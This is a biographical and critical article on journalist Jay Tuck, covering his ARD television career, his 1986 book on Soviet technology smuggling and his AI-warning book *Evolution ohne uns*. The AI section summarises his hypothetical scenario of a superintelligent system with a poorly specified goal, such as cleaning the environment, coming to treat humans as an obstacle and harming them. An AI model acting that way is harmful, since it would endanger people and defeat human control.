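# Jay Tuck: from German television and espionage reporting to a book on the dangers of AI

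## Tuck's career in television and how well it is documented

Jay Tuck (born 1945) is an American journalist who worked in German television for about thirty years and later became a writer and lecturer on artificial intelligence. His German book *Evolution ohne uns* ("Evolution without us", 2016) asks whether AI will kill us. Tuck writes about this as a reporter, not a computer scientist. In the transcript in WYSO's *Defense Expert To Speak About Artificial Intelligence Challenges At Antioch Symposium* (2019), a radio interviewer asks him whether reality is catching up with science fiction, and he replies that he is an investigative journalist and that his book has 365 footnotes. His promoters rely on his career even more. Premium Speakers, an agency that offers his lectures, calls him a "US security expert". Readers deciding how far to trust the AI book therefore have reason to ask what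 Tuck did before it and who else can confirm it.

Tuck spent nearly all of his career with ARD, the joint organisation of Germany's regional public broadcasters, which runs a national television channel. He worked mainly for Norddeutscher Rundfunk (NDR), the ARD member in Hamburg. ARD's late-evening news magazine, *Tagesthemen*, has been on the air since 1978, according to *Nachrichtensprecher, Moderatoren und Redakteure im Studio*, a list from bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education.

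Most of the chronology comes from Tuck himself. The fullest version is Airtime Dubai's *Jay Tuck*, a CV on the website of the media company he founded in the Gulf. It doesn't mention the AI book, so he probably wrote it before 2016. He tells the story again, with different dates, in Filmvoices' *Jay's Biography*, on the website for his voice-over work. Most of the other accounts are profiles from speakers' agencies, which have an interest in making him sound important.

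### From Ohio to Hamburg

Tuck studied economics at Antioch College in Yellow Springs, Ohio. This is one of the few points that an institution with its own records confirms. Antioch College's *Alumnus to Lead Symposium Exploring Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists him in the class of 1968 with a bachelor's degree in economics, though according to his CV he was there until 1969. He also worked at WYSO, then the college's radio station, and his CV lists him as its manager. When WYSO interviewed him in 2019, the interviewer introduced him as someone who had started out there, and Tuck recalled doing animal voices for children's shows. He went on to do voice work for commercials and cinema trailers alongside his journalism for decades.

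Several profiles give Tuck's career a more prestigious start. Premium Speakers says he launched it at the US Treasury in Washington. The Airtime Dubai CV lists the Treasury under education, among work-study jobs that also include the Federal Trade Commission, social work in Harlem and a small newspaper in Indiana. The German edition of *Jay Tuck*, from another agency, London Speaker Bureau, places the Treasury job during his studies, while the English edition describes it as the launch of his career. It was more likely a student job, since that is Tuck's own account and the less flattering one. The department is also uncertain, because Tuck names the Justice Department instead on Filmvoices.

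Tuck's first media jobs after college were in New York. His CV lists work in 1968 and 1969 as a production assistant on *King*, a cinema documentary about Martin Luther King, and as an assistant producer on a CBS documentary about nursing homes. He then left for Germany. According to the agency A-Speakers, he went because the United States had recognised him as a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, and he did two years of civilian service in Hamburg. The CV doesn't mention this service, but its dates are consistent with it, since the New York work ends in 1969 and his freelance television work starts in 1971. Tuck also says that he was the satirist and disc jockey on a weekly radio programme, *The Jay Tuck Show*, from 1969. If both accounts are right, he was on German radio while still doing his service.

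### Reporter and editor at ARD

Tuck began at NDR in 1971 as a freelancer for local television. According to A-Speakers, he interviewed entertainers and artists, including Johnny Cash, Joan Baez and Andy Warhol. He took a staff job in 1975 and, according to the Airtime Dubai CV, spent the next fourteen years reporting mainly for two investigative programmes on the ARD channel, NDR's *Panorama* and *Monitor*, which is made by the Cologne member station WDR. He covered organised crime, espionage, pollution, politics and police corruption. He also lists freelance work for the BBC's *Panorama*, a separate programme with the same name, for which he says he located former Nazis and traced computer smugglers working for the KGB, the Soviet security service. The smuggling became the subject of his 1986 book *High-Tech Espionage*.

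Accounts differ on how much Tuck produced. In his CV he claims over 500 "television documentaries and news reports" from 1975 to 1989. That is about three a month, a believable pace for short news items but not for documentaries or long investigations, so news reports must make up much of the total. The agencies tend to drop this distinction. London Speaker Bureau's two editions both describe over 500 *investigative* pieces, and Filmvoices credits him with 600 films. None of these accounts lists the titles.

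In 1989 Tuck moved from reporting to the *Tagesthemen* desk. As foreign editor he handled assignments, satellite links and travel for ARD's 42 foreign correspondents. From 1996 until 2003, again according to his own CV, he was the programme's "Executive News Editor", responsible for all aspects of its content. This is the most senior post he claims, and the accounts disagree about it more than about anything else. A-Speakers calls him executive producer, Antioch College calls him executive news director, and Premium Speakers calls him head of the programme. CSA's *Jay Tuck*, another agency profile, calls him "Executive Director at ARD" and doesn't mention *Tagesthemen* next to that title.

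| Account | Senior post | When or how long | End of work at ARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airtime Dubai | Executive News Editor | 1996–2003 | Early retirement in 2003, under a heading that runs to 2004 |
| London Speaker Bureau, Asian site | Executive News Editor | From 1990 | Early retirement in 2004 |
| Filmvoices, biography | Executive News Editor | No dates | Retired in 2005 |
| Filmvoices, lecture page | Executive News Director | Twelve years | No date |
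| London Speaker Bureau, German edition | *Nachrichtenchef* | "Many years" | No date |

The German title is the most useful of these, because the English ones are all translations of some German original. *Nachrichtenchef der ARD-Tagesthemen* means roughly "chief of news at *Tagesthemen*", which fits an editor who runs the news side of one programme. It does not clearly mean the head of the whole editorial team, who would ordinarily be called *Leiter* or *Redaktionsleiter*, and it is very different from a directorship at ARD, which is an organisation of broadcasters rather than a single newsroom. However, the title comes from an agency's sales sheet, and no ARD or NDR document confirming it has been found. Public lists such as the one from bpb help little, because they cover the people who appear on camera.

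The dates are harder to reconcile. The CV lists seven years as executive news editor, but Tuck's own lecture page lists twelve. Tuck dates his promotion to 1996, while London Speaker Bureau dates it to 1990, close to the year in which he became foreign editor according to the CV. Someone may have combined the two *Tagesthemen* posts, which would explain the earlier date, although the posts together lasted fourteen years, not twelve.

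The different years given for Tuck's retirement, 2003, 2004 and 2005, could reflect different definitions of retirement. German employees who retire early often stop work some time before their contract formally ends, and someone who does this might honestly give different years to different people. Nothing shows that Tuck had such an arrangement. The common claim that he spent 35 years at ARD is too high on any of these dates. He worked there for 34 years if counted from his first freelance job in 1971 to the latest retirement date, and 28 if counted from his staff job in 1975 to the earliest.

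### The Gulf wars

Tuck told WYSO that he had twice been a war correspondent, "in harm's way with the soldiers", and that many people were hurt while he was there. According to the Airtime Dubai CV, he reported from Saudi Arabia and post-war Iraq for *Tagesschau*, ARD's main news bulletin, and travelled into Kuwait with the first convoy after the country's liberation. He writes that he came under fire repeatedly, filed more than 100 television and radio items, and was responsible for the ARD crew's safety as well as the reporting.

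The CV dates the two wars to "1991 & 2002", but the US-led invasion of Iraq began in March 2003. The second date may be a mistake, or Tuck may have been in the region during the build-up. The most specific scenes he describes, in Saudi Arabia and newly liberated Kuwait, are from 1991. "Post-war Iraq" could refer to either conflict, and nothing else he describes is clearly from the second.

By his own chronology, Tuck was an editor during both wars, running the foreign desk in 1991 and the *Tagesthemen* news operation in 2002 and 2003. A broadcaster could reasonably send an editor with reporting experience to a war, but this chronology means Tuck went to the front on two assignments during an editing career and did not spend years as a full-time war correspondent. The agencies prefer to call him a "combat correspondent", which obscures this.

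The agencies have also extended the list of places. London Speaker Bureau adds the battlefields of Ukraine and the aircraft carrier USS Truman "in wartime". Neither is in the CV. The US Navy commissioned the Truman only in 1998, so he cannot have visited it during the first Gulf war. The fighting in Ukraine began long after he had left ARD, and Premium Speakers connects Ukraine with research for a later book on AI in warfare.

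### Computers in the newsroom and a programme for Al Jazeera

While he was foreign editor, between 1989 and 1995, Tuck also worked on the computers that ARD's news operation in Hamburg was just introducing. According to the Airtime Dubai CV, he adapted the broadcasting software to the newsroom's needs, designed its architecture, wrote keyboard macros (stored commands triggered by a single keystroke) and trained the staff. He did similar work as a consultant for the private channel SAT-1 and several regional ARD stations, and advised Norcom Systems, a Munich company, on user interfaces and newsroom design. He also designed a satellite network to improve telephone and computer links for ARD's Moscow bureau. He places that job in the Soviet era, which ended in late 1991, so it must date from the beginning of the period.

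Tuck is the only source for this part of the record. It is still fairly easy to believe, because it is modest and concrete, and the agencies that sell him as an AI speaker do not use it. By this account, he knew more about computers than a casual user and had watched and helped his profession reorganise its work around software. This was not experience in AI research, because macros and newsroom databases follow instructions that a person has written, while the systems that worry Tuck in his later lectures learn from data.

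After ARD he went into business in the United Arab Emirates. His company, Airtime Dubai, made a weekly programme on science and technology for Al Jazeera's Arabic news channel, with Tuck as executive producer. The CV gives the programme's Arabic title, *An Kathab*, and London Speaker Bureau gives an English one, *Understanding Tomorrow*. The sources also disagree on when the company was founded. Tuck gives 2004, after his retirement, but A-Speakers gives 2001, which would mean he started it while still a senior editor at *Tagesthemen*.

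Every account of the programme that mentions an audience puts it at 40 million viewers. None cites a survey, a year or a method, and such a round number looks more like an estimate of the channel's total reach than a count of people watching one technology magazine. Airtime Dubai also had a commercial reason to quote the figure, since Tuck describes the company on the same page of his CV as a sales agent for broadcast airtime, offering western corporations the chance to advertise in the Gulf. The programme matters more for the later AI book than the size of its audience because, if Tuck's account is right, he spent part of his sixties explaining new technology to the general public every week.

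### Traces outside Tuck's own accounts

Many websites describe Tuck's television career, but their accounts are not independent of one another. Antioch College and A-Speakers both write of "his 35 years at the German network" and then give the same figure of over 500 television segments. CSA shares further phrases with them about his reports on security policy and espionage. The text has evidently passed from one publicist to the next. The college is a good source for his degree, but its account of his time at ARD repeats publicity.

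The oddest claim to have spread in this way is that Tuck holds "military clearances in eight countries", as Premium Speakers puts it. An English-speaking reader will take this to mean that eight governments have vetted him for access to secrets. The German edition of the London Speaker Bureau profile has *militärische Genehmigungen für acht Länder*, which is closer to "military permits for eight countries". These could be permits to film on a base or travel with troops, which would be unremarkable for a reporter who covered wars and weapons. Neither version names the countries or the authorities, and the claim is missing from his CV. Unless someone produces the documents, it should not count when judging what he writes about secret weapons programmes.

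There is little direct evidence of Tuck's television work. A quick web search turns up no *Panorama* credits for him and none of his reports from the 1991 war. This proves little, because programme credits from the 1970s and 1980s often never reached the web. The archives of NDR and ARD would be the place to look. For now, the evidence for the *Tagesthemen* posts and the war reporting comes from Tuck and people repeating him. It would be strange to invent a senior post at a national news programme, where hundreds of colleagues could contradict him, so there is some reason to accept the outline of his career. There is much less reason to accept particulars such as the number of films or the hostile fire.

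His print journalism is better documented. Tuck's CV lists articles under his own name in *Der Spiegel*, *Stern*, *Die Zeit*, *Die Welt* and *Time*, among others. Simple searches for his name in *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel* find no articles, and *Stern* has not been checked. However, a bibliographic database of German publications on Russia and the Soviet Union lists his article *Der Deutsche Bruchhausen ist für die Amerikaner eine Schlüsselfigur* ("The German Bruchhausen is a key figure for the Americans"), published in *Die Welt* on 26 August 1986, page 7. The article was part of a series on the illegal trade in high technology from West to East.

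A U.S. review of Tuck's book *High-Tech Espionage*, in Kirkus Reviews, describes him in those years as an American journalist working out of West Germany who had helped to break one of the smuggling cases he wrote about. The reviewer may have taken that detail from the book, so it is weaker evidence than the newspaper entry. But readers can check the book, unlike most of the television reports.

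## High-Tech Espionage: the 1986 book on Soviet technology smuggling

*High-Tech Espionage* came out in New York in August 1986, while Tuck was a reporter for *Panorama* and *Monitor*. Subtitled *How the KGB Smuggles NATO's Strategic Secrets to Moscow*, it deals largely with computers and electronics that Western governments had banned companies from selling to communist countries. According to Kirkus Reviews, Tuck describes eight recent smuggling cases. James R. Kuhlman, a librarian at the University of Georgia, wrote in a *Library Journal* review reproduced on the German book-swapping site Tauschticket that the book also covers the importance of Western technology in Eastern weapons, the "sorry state" of Soviet electronics and the failure to stop the trade.

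### Why Moscow wanted the machines

The Soviet Union had excellent scientists but poor factories. In *The Farewell Dossier*, published by the CIA, Gus Weiss writes that Soviet managers had trouble turning laboratory results into products, and that the country was more than a decade behind the West in computers and microelectronics. Weiss worked on technology policy for the US government from the Nixon to the Reagan years. The largest computers worried him most, because governments used them for nuclear weapons calculations and cryptography. By 1982 the CIA expected Moscow to seek lasers, air-defence radars, computer designs and software, and complete processes for making microelectronics, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

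In 1970 the Soviet leadership created Directorate T, a branch of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, to collect Western science and technology. Two state bodies, one for science and one for the arms industry, told it what to look for, and its officers abroad, known as Line X, did the collecting. Military intelligence and the East European services helped. According to U.S. News & World Report's *How Soviets Steal U.S. High-Tech Secrets* (1985), the science committee kept a shopping list as thick as a telephone book, updated it every year, and assigned each item to the KGB or an allied service. Some methods were simple. Weiss tells of a Soviet guest at Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

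Western states used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee, to agree which goods to keep from communist countries. It dated from 1949 and worked by informal consensus. Members drew up common lists, which included civilian goods with military uses, and a country wanting to sell something above the agreed limit had to ask for an exception. CoCom included Japan and was separate from NATO, although Kirkus and Weiss both connect the two. Each government issued its own licences and policed its own exporters.

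The rules changed with the political climate. In 1974 President Nixon let companies sell somewhat more powerful computers to the East, but kept the largest ones off limits and restricted the sale of the technology for making them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter cancelled several computer sales and blocked equipment meant for the Kama River truck plant. The Pentagon official Richard Perle told Congress that the Soviet army had used Kama trucks in the invasion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984).

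According to the Kirkus summary of the book, Soviet bloc countries could buy much of what they needed on the open market until controls tightened after the invasion of Afghanistan, and have lately relied on covert methods. This slightly oversimplifies the history, because the smuggling trade already existed. Directorate T was almost ten years old when the controls tightened, and a US court had indicted two of the best-known West German dealers, Richard Mueller and Werner Bruchhausen, in 1977. The new restrictions probably gave the smugglers more business.

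### From Boston to Bulgaria

Most of this smuggling was diversion, in which export-controlled goods are sent to a forbidden buyer through a permitted one. U.S. News & World Report put diversion at 75 percent of illicit high-technology shipments. In one of Tuck's cases, strategically important computers left Boston, supposedly for West Germany, and ended up in Bulgaria. Kirkus does not explain how they got there, but it lists the smugglers' general methods, including dummy corporations and doctored waybills.

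A smuggling operation began when a Soviet or East European customer ordered a particular machine from a Western dealer willing to get it. The KGB rarely appeared openly at this stage, so an American manufacturer dealt only with another businessman.

The dealer then needed a false end user with a believable, lawful use for the goods. In a case covered by The Washington Post's *Jury Convicts Exporter of Sensitive Items* (1983), the owner of a small Virginia firm told his suppliers that the components were for a factory in West Virginia or for a CIA contract. Neither the factory nor the contract existed, and some of the parts went to a company in Vienna. For a shipment like the one from Boston, a West German customer would be just as suitable. West Germany belonged to CoCom, so an American exporter had no obvious reason to refuse.

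Mueller had been on a US list of forbidden customers since 1981, but Time magazine reported that he still obtained two VAX minicomputers made by the Massachusetts company Digital Equipment. He bought them from the company's West German subsidiary through Deutsche Integrated Time, a dummy company he controlled, which hid that he was the real buyer. The CIA credited Mueller with a network of more than sixty companies and Bruchhausen with as many as fifty, so closing one would have achieved little.

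After the goods reached the permitted country, the smugglers needed new or altered papers. A waybill states a cargo's contents and destination, so changing it allowed the same crate to leave for somewhere else. Some dealers thought they didn't need to deceive the Germans. *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)*, a private research page, reproduces testimony from a man named Koenig, who had worked for a company in that ring. He said its executives in Germany believed they were breaking no German law, because the goods never formally entered the country and were only "in-transit" to Switzerland and then the Soviet Union. Switzerland, Austria and Sweden were useful for the last leg because they were outside CoCom.

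Mueller's largest known shipment followed a longer version of this route. The computers went from the United States to a front company in South Africa, then to Germany and on towards Sweden. West German customs stopped part of the cargo in Hamburg on 9 November 1983, and Regan, the US Treasury secretary, thanked the German finance minister in his *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg* (1983). Later that month Swedish police and customs were watching four more crates in the port of Helsingborg, according to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983). The authorities recovered seven of fifteen containers, but Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, said that most of the equipment had reached the Soviets.

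Bulgaria was a destination in its own right as well as a route to Moscow, so the Boston computers could have stayed there or gone on to the Soviet Union. When US customs arrested a man in 1988 for allegedly trying to send a $1.1 million VAX to Bulgaria, an agent described the country as the centre of computer technology in the Soviet bloc, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

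### The case Tuck helped to break

Kirkus doesn't say which of the eight cases Tuck helped to break, or what he did. In his CV, Tuck claims only the tracing work for the BBC. Kuhlman says Tuck came across the subject while pursuing another story.

Two cases are plausible candidates. The Hamburg seizure took place in the city where Tuck lived and worked, and Bruchhausen was the subject of his article in *Die Welt* in August 1986. Neither connection shows that he helped investigators. The accounts of the Hamburg seizure credit customs officers and don't mention a journalist. The book is the obvious place to check, and it has an index and bibliographies, according to East Carolina University's library catalogue.

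### Tuck's argument against the record

According to Kirkus, Tuck presents the trade as global white-collar crime, run by corrupt contractors and middlemen who wanted money. The court cases support him and also show that the law treated smugglers more leniently than spies. William Bell, a radar engineer who sold secret documents to Polish intelligence for $110,000, got eight years in prison. The owners of Spawr Optical, who illegally sold the Soviet Union mirrors of a kind meant for American laser weapons, got suspended sentences, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Kuhlman mentions polished mirrors for laser weapons in his review, so Tuck probably discusses this case. Export violations were also not extraditable, and Mueller and Bruchhausen were both still free at the end of 1984.

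Tuck also criticises CoCom, which he calls a "toothless watchdog" that many Europeans wanted to keep weak for the sake of trade. The description fits an organisation that ran on consensus and left enforcement to governments whose own companies were selling the goods. It is less fair to the West German customs service, which had stopped the VAX shipment. Bryen also said in 1984 that most Western countries were closing ranks. But a scandal that became public in 1987, the year after the book came out, strengthened Tuck's criticism. Companies in two CoCom countries, Toshiba Machine in Japan and Kongsberg in Norway, had supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and controls that it used to make quieter submarine propellers.

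He also doubted that the Reagan administration had the will to stop the trade, and blamed reasons of state, self-interest and inertia. By 1982 the administration had publicly proposed stronger export controls, a longer list of critical technologies and more work against industrial espionage, but it also had a large legal trade to protect. U.S. News & World Report put American technology exports at over $60 billion in 1984, and officials were granting about 100,000 individual licences a year for high-technology goods.

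The secret part of the response was more aggressive than Tuck's readers could have known. In 1981 France told Reagan that it had a source inside Directorate T, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, who had supplied about 4,000 KGB documents. They identified more than 200 Line X officers. Weiss writes that Western governments then expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and that Line X collapsed in Europe as a result. The CIA also used the Soviets' list of wanted technology to feed Line X faulty products, including computer chips that ended up in military equipment. Weiss had proposed this scheme himself, so he is not a neutral judge of its success. If he is roughly right, Directorate T was already badly damaged when Tuck's book appeared, and the Americans had deliberately supplied some of the technology reaching Moscow.

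It is harder to determine how much the stolen technology helped the Soviet Union. In the years before the book, officials in Washington reported that the Soviet Union had collected more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents in five years. Estimates presented to Congress put Soviet savings in military research at over $100 billion. Perle said that the American lead in computers and microelectronics had shrunk from ten to twelve years in the mid-1960s to three to five. These officials were arguing for tighter controls, so they had a reason to stress the damage.

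Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, gave a very different estimate. He wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union trailed the West by fifteen years in computers and microelectronics and had never built a supercomputer of its own. Perle and Sagdeev may have had different dates or machines in mind, but that would hardly explain a difference of ten years or more between their estimates. Sagdeev knew the Soviet laboratories from the inside and had no export policy to defend, so his estimate is more believable.

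The thefts were still useful. Weiss found in Vetrov's documents that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its targets, and he concluded that Soviet research relied largely on Western work. Weapons designers could save years by starting from a proven design. Industry as a whole gained less, probably because stolen machines didn't fix badly organised factories. According to the CIA's director, William Casey, Soviet chip makers copied American circuits down to the flaws in the samples, and by the time a copy was in production the original was no longer new. By Kuhlman's account, Tuck wrote about both the weakness of Soviet electronics and the value of Western technology to Soviet weapons, so he seems to have been closer to Sagdeev's view than Perle was in his testimony.

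### Reviews and a rival book

In July 1986, before publication, the Kirkus reviewer called the book "temperate" and "meticulously researched", praised the writing, and compared much of it to a good thriller. Kuhlman found it readable and suitable for general readers, but "very similar" to *Techno-Bandits*, which *Library Journal* had reviewed in October 1984. The Tauschticket listing gives Kuhlman's name and library but not the issue his review appeared in, and the original has not been found. The wording looks like an ordinary *Library Journal* notice, and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

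*High-Tech Espionage* resembles *Techno-Bandits* (1984), in which Melvern, Anning and Hebditch had already described the Soviet campaign, the black-market dealers and the Pentagon's attempts to stop them. They also explained why Soviet computing lagged and covered the rivalry between the US customs service and the Commerce Department. Kirkus Reviews praised the last chapter of *Techno-Bandits*, on problems such as how anyone can embargo information, but called the book "regrettably two-faced" and pointed out that its opening story rested chiefly on three anonymous officials.

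Tuck was therefore not the first to tell this story in a popular book, though he may have documented it better. The overlap between the two books doesn't suggest copying, since courts, congressional committees and newspapers were discussing the subject at the time. The reviews don't establish that Tuck got his facts right, because they are short notices for booksellers and librarians, and neither reviewer mentions checking the cases independently.

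### Editions, translations and *Direktorat T*

Tuck's CV lists the book under several titles and dates his work as an author to 1985–1987, without giving a year for each edition. Tübingen's criminology catalogue dates the first American edition, which has 211 pages, to 1986. The French defence ministry's digital library also dates the French translation, *La Guerre des ordinateurs*, to 1986. The 2002 date that circulates online for the French edition is wrong.

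| Title | Publisher | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *High-Tech Espionage* | St. Martin's Press, New York | 1986 | Library catalogues, Kirkus Reviews |
| *The T Directorate* (paperback) | St. Martin's Press, New York | No separate date | Tuck's CV |
| *High-Tech Espionage* | Sidgwick & Jackson, London | No separate date | Tuck's CV |
| *High-Tech Espionage* (paperback) | Futura | 1987 | Tauschticket |
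| *La Guerre des ordinateurs* | Plon, Paris | 1986 | French defence library |
| *Die Computerspione* | Heyne, Munich | No separate date | Tuck's CV |
| *Il gioco della conchiglia* | Adnkronos, Rome | No separate date | Tuck's CV |
| *The Computer War* (in Greek) | Roes, Athens | No separate date | Tuck's CV |

The Italian title means "the shell game", a street swindle in which a pea disappears under one of several moving shells. It describes a diversion better than the English title does.

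According to publicity for Tuck, the book was published in fourteen countries. These editions come from six: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Greece. Counting countries where shops sold an imported edition, such as Austria for the German one or Canada for the English one, could give a higher number, but most readers would not consider that publication. Tuck's own CV lists no publisher in a seventh country, so six is the safer figure.

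*Direktorat T* (1988), subtitled *Industriespionage des Ostens* ("Industrial espionage by the East"), is a separate book. Kriminalistik Verlag, a specialist publisher in Heidelberg, released it in a series on criminological research and practice. Online lists date this book to 2002 too, but Open Library's record has 1988, a year after the period in Tuck's CV. He writes there that he "authored and co-published" it, while the record lists him as one of its editors. His wording is probably a mistranslation, because the German verb *herausgeben* can mean either "edit" or "publish". The criminology catalogue separately lists a 21-page chapter, *Ziele – was suchen Spione?* (1988) ("Targets: what are spies looking for?"), which fits a collection of essays.

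## Evolution ohne uns: how Tuck came to warn about AI

Tuck published *Evolution ohne uns* in 2016, 28 years after *Direktorat T*. He told WYSO that he had planned to write about Big Data, the analysis of very large collections of information, but other writers "were faster than me", so he turned the project into a book on AI. He called the switch "a very wise decision", because audiences all over the world were now booking him to speak.

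In the same interview he gave a longer explanation, based on his earlier career. He had started with weapons and defence systems, he had seen as a war correspondent how much depended on technology, and his first book was about the smuggling of NATO technology to the Soviet Union. He said he had been working "around this subject for 15 years". Fifteen years before 2019 was 2004, long after the smuggling book but close to the start of his technology programme for Al Jazeera, though he may have picked a round number.

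The two explanations are compatible. Tuck's reporting on weapons would explain why he was writing about computers and security, and the crowded market for Big Data books would explain why he settled on AI. His remark about the market is easier to believe because it doesn't add to his standing as an expert.

### Three years of research

Tuck's publicists say he spent three years on the research. According to CSA, he interviewed drone pilots, intelligence sources, futurists and Silicon Valley specialists. The notes to Awakened Humanity Podcast's *#01 Interview with Jay Tuck* (2018) add that the pilots were in Germany and the United States, and that he also talked to "countless AI experts". The description of his best-known lecture, *Artificial intelligence: it will kill us*, goes further and says he did research at US drone bases, the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and AI research institutions.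 A reporter can interview intelligence sources without doing research at an agency. None of these accounts names a pilot, an official or a scientist.

A photograph does support one of the visits. It appears in CIO's *KI*, an article on a German website for IT managers, and shows Tuck with what the caption calls a "killer drone" at Holloman Air Force Base. The picture is credited to Tuck himself. Holloman is in New Mexico, where, Tuck told WYSO, pilots sit in a container and kill Taliban fighters in Afghanistan. The photograph is decent evidence that he got onto the base. Air forces often let reporters do that, so it isn't much evidence of what he learned there.

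Drone pilots could tell Tuck a great deal about killing at a distance. But a person flies the Predator and the Reaper by remote control and decides when to fire, so their crews had no special knowledge of how a self-learning system behaves. For that he needed the AI experts, and it would help to know who they were.

### Software that "writes itself"

Tuck defines AI as "software that writes itself", according to Antioch College's *Symposium on Artificial Intelligence Led by Jay Tuck ’68* (2019), a report on a lecture he gave in Dayton, Ohio. He says people wrote and controlled older software, while AI develops independently and at speeds that are hard to grasp. He described training in the same way on WYSO, saying that nobody sits at a keyboard writing code and that the machine takes in huge quantities of data and keeps getting better at predicting what will happen.

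The phrase "writes itself" is about half right. In machine learning, engineers still write a program, choose the data and decide what counts as success. The program then adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until its results improve. Nobody chooses those settings by hand, so the engineers often can't say why the finished system gave a particular answer. This is the main worry in the description of the TEDx talk, which warns that most AI systems cannot explain themselves and asks whether people will let them make decisions anyway. But the phrase also suggests that a system chooses its own purpose, which does not follow from how engineers train it.

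Tuck often uses large numbers. In Dayton he said that AI was "1,000 times smarter" than human intelligence, moved 100,000 times as fast as human thought and digested information a million times faster. There is no scale on which anything could be a thousand times smarter than a person, so the first figure just means "much smarter".

Tuck's favourite number is easier to check. He said on WYSO that an AI system can digest 200 million pages in three seconds, and Antioch College repeated the claim when announcing his lecture. He gave no source on air, but the figure matches IBM's publicity for Watson, the computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson held about 200 million pages and could answer a question in roughly three seconds. IBM's engineers had loaded and indexed the pages beforehand, and Watson searched that index when a question came. Tuck presented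 this search as reading, and by 2019 the example was eight years old.

The book's main argument doesn't depend on these figures. According to the publisher's summary of the updated edition, *Evolution ohne uns* (2021), people hand more responsibility every day to intelligent programs that manage cities, energy, food and natural resources. A computer far more intelligent than its makers could come to treat human beings as a disruption, and act accordingly, while carrying out the goals they had programmed into it. Tuck told WYSO that computers have no feelings or fear of death and only try to do their job. If that job is to keep the environment clean, he said, the machine will soon work out that people are driving the SUVs and dirtying the water.

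This argument is better than the talk's title suggests. The machine in the example is dangerous because it has a badly defined goal and enough power to pursue it, not because it hates anyone or wants to rule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), so Tuck was popularising an existing idea. Tuck puts more stress on how the machine would get its power. He argues that people would gradually give it away because machines are so good at what they do. His usual example is the stock exchange. As a television producer, he wanted his reporters on the trading floor but couldn't get them in because of the noise and crowds. Now the floor is nearly empty because software does the trading.

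Tuck overstates the danger when he says that responsibility handed over in this way "will never return to humans". Companies withdraw software that fails, and stock exchanges stop automated trading when prices fall too quickly. Going back does become harder once nobody remembers how to do the work by hand, or if a competitor who keeps the machine would win. Tuck's point about time is sounder. He told WYSO that a new cancer drug takes five or six years to be approved, while anyone can put an app on the market at once, however much it changes people's lives. The printing press and the steam engine took decades or centuries to spread, so societies had time to think about them.

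The book's subtitle is a question about whether AI will kill us, but in the talk Tuck declares that it will. IslamiCity's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reproduces the talk's video description with a date of 31 January 2017. Tuck's reasoning supports at most the claim that AI could kill us, and the publisher's summary also uses "could".

### Weapons, cameras and the search for good news

WVXU's *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Us All Writer and Speaker Says* (2019) reports that in his TEDx talk, Tuck describes technology corporations, defence contractors and the US government working together on robots that could cause trouble for every side in a conflict. His main concern here is the "kill decision", the choice to fire at a person. He told WYSO that humans still make this decision because American law requires a human in the loop. He said many drones already carry software that could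 make it, but the military has switched that software off. He added that the Pentagon has written explicitly, in documents he published, that it wants machines to decide on their own.

The rule he mentions is weaker than he thinks. It comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive, which is department policy, not a statute. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean that a person must approve each shot. The Pentagon could therefore allow more autonomy without asking Congress to change a law, which makes Tuck's concern more reasonable. His claim about dormant software in existing drones is much harder to assess, because he named no aircraft.

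He doesn't oppose military AI, though. In the same interview he praised drones that can hit one truck where bombers in the Second World War would have destroyed a village, and he looked forward to mosquito-sized ones that could stop a sniper and save lives. He is more consistently critical of surveillance. In Dayton he warned that cameras with facial recognition can follow the movements and habits of thousands of people and in effect override their right to privacy.

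Tuck says much less about what anyone should do. He told Antioch College that AI "needs to be limited", without saying by whom or how. He told WYSO that his publisher wanted some good news at the end of the book, and that the best he could come up with was control from within the industry. He hoped that AI engineers would raise the alarm as atomic scientists had done after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He calls his own contribution a wake-up call and readily admits that he doesn't have the answers.

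The comparison with the atomic scientists is weaker than Tuck supposes. He said millions died in the two cities, but the usual estimates run from about 110,000 to 210,000. He also said the builders of the bomb didn't know what they were doing until it exploded, but a group of them, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the US government in June 1945 not to use it on Japan without warning. The government went ahead. If AI follows the same course, its engineers may well warn of the danger and have no say in what happens next.

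### The two books compared

In *High-Tech Espionage*, Tuck warned that a hostile state was stealing Western computers and that the West guarded them badly. Nobody in the book feared the computers themselves, but thirty years later Tuck presented the technology as the danger, whoever owned it, since keeping it from Moscow would not help much if a system in Washington or California went wrong.

This also changed the kind of evidence Tuck could use. The smuggling cases in his 1986 book were over and had produced indictments, customs seizures and convictions, so a sceptical reader could look up a trial. The 365 footnotes in *Evolution ohne uns* may well show that he reported existing technology carefully, but no document from 2016 could establish what a machine more intelligent than people would do. Readers have to judge his forecast by his reasoning and by the experts he chose to believe.

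Tuck's remedies changed even more. In 1986 he had criticised greedy middlemen and weak government controls. By 2019 he still had no confidence in governments. He told WYSO that he had met too many lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Germany to think they would understand AI. But he now placed his hope in people inside the industry, who work for companies with a lot of money at stake. He could reply that he trusts the engineers, not their employers. Even so, when he wrote *High-Tech Espionage* he would have had hard questions about an industry policing itself.

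### Wahlster's objection

Many German computer scientists would have found the book's premise far-fetched. The year before it appeared, Wolfgang Wahlster, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), told the German computing magazine Computerwoche that it was "science fiction" to claim AI could become independent and threaten humanity. He was responding to warnings from well-known entrepreneurs and scientists, and especially to the American futurist Ray Kurzweil.

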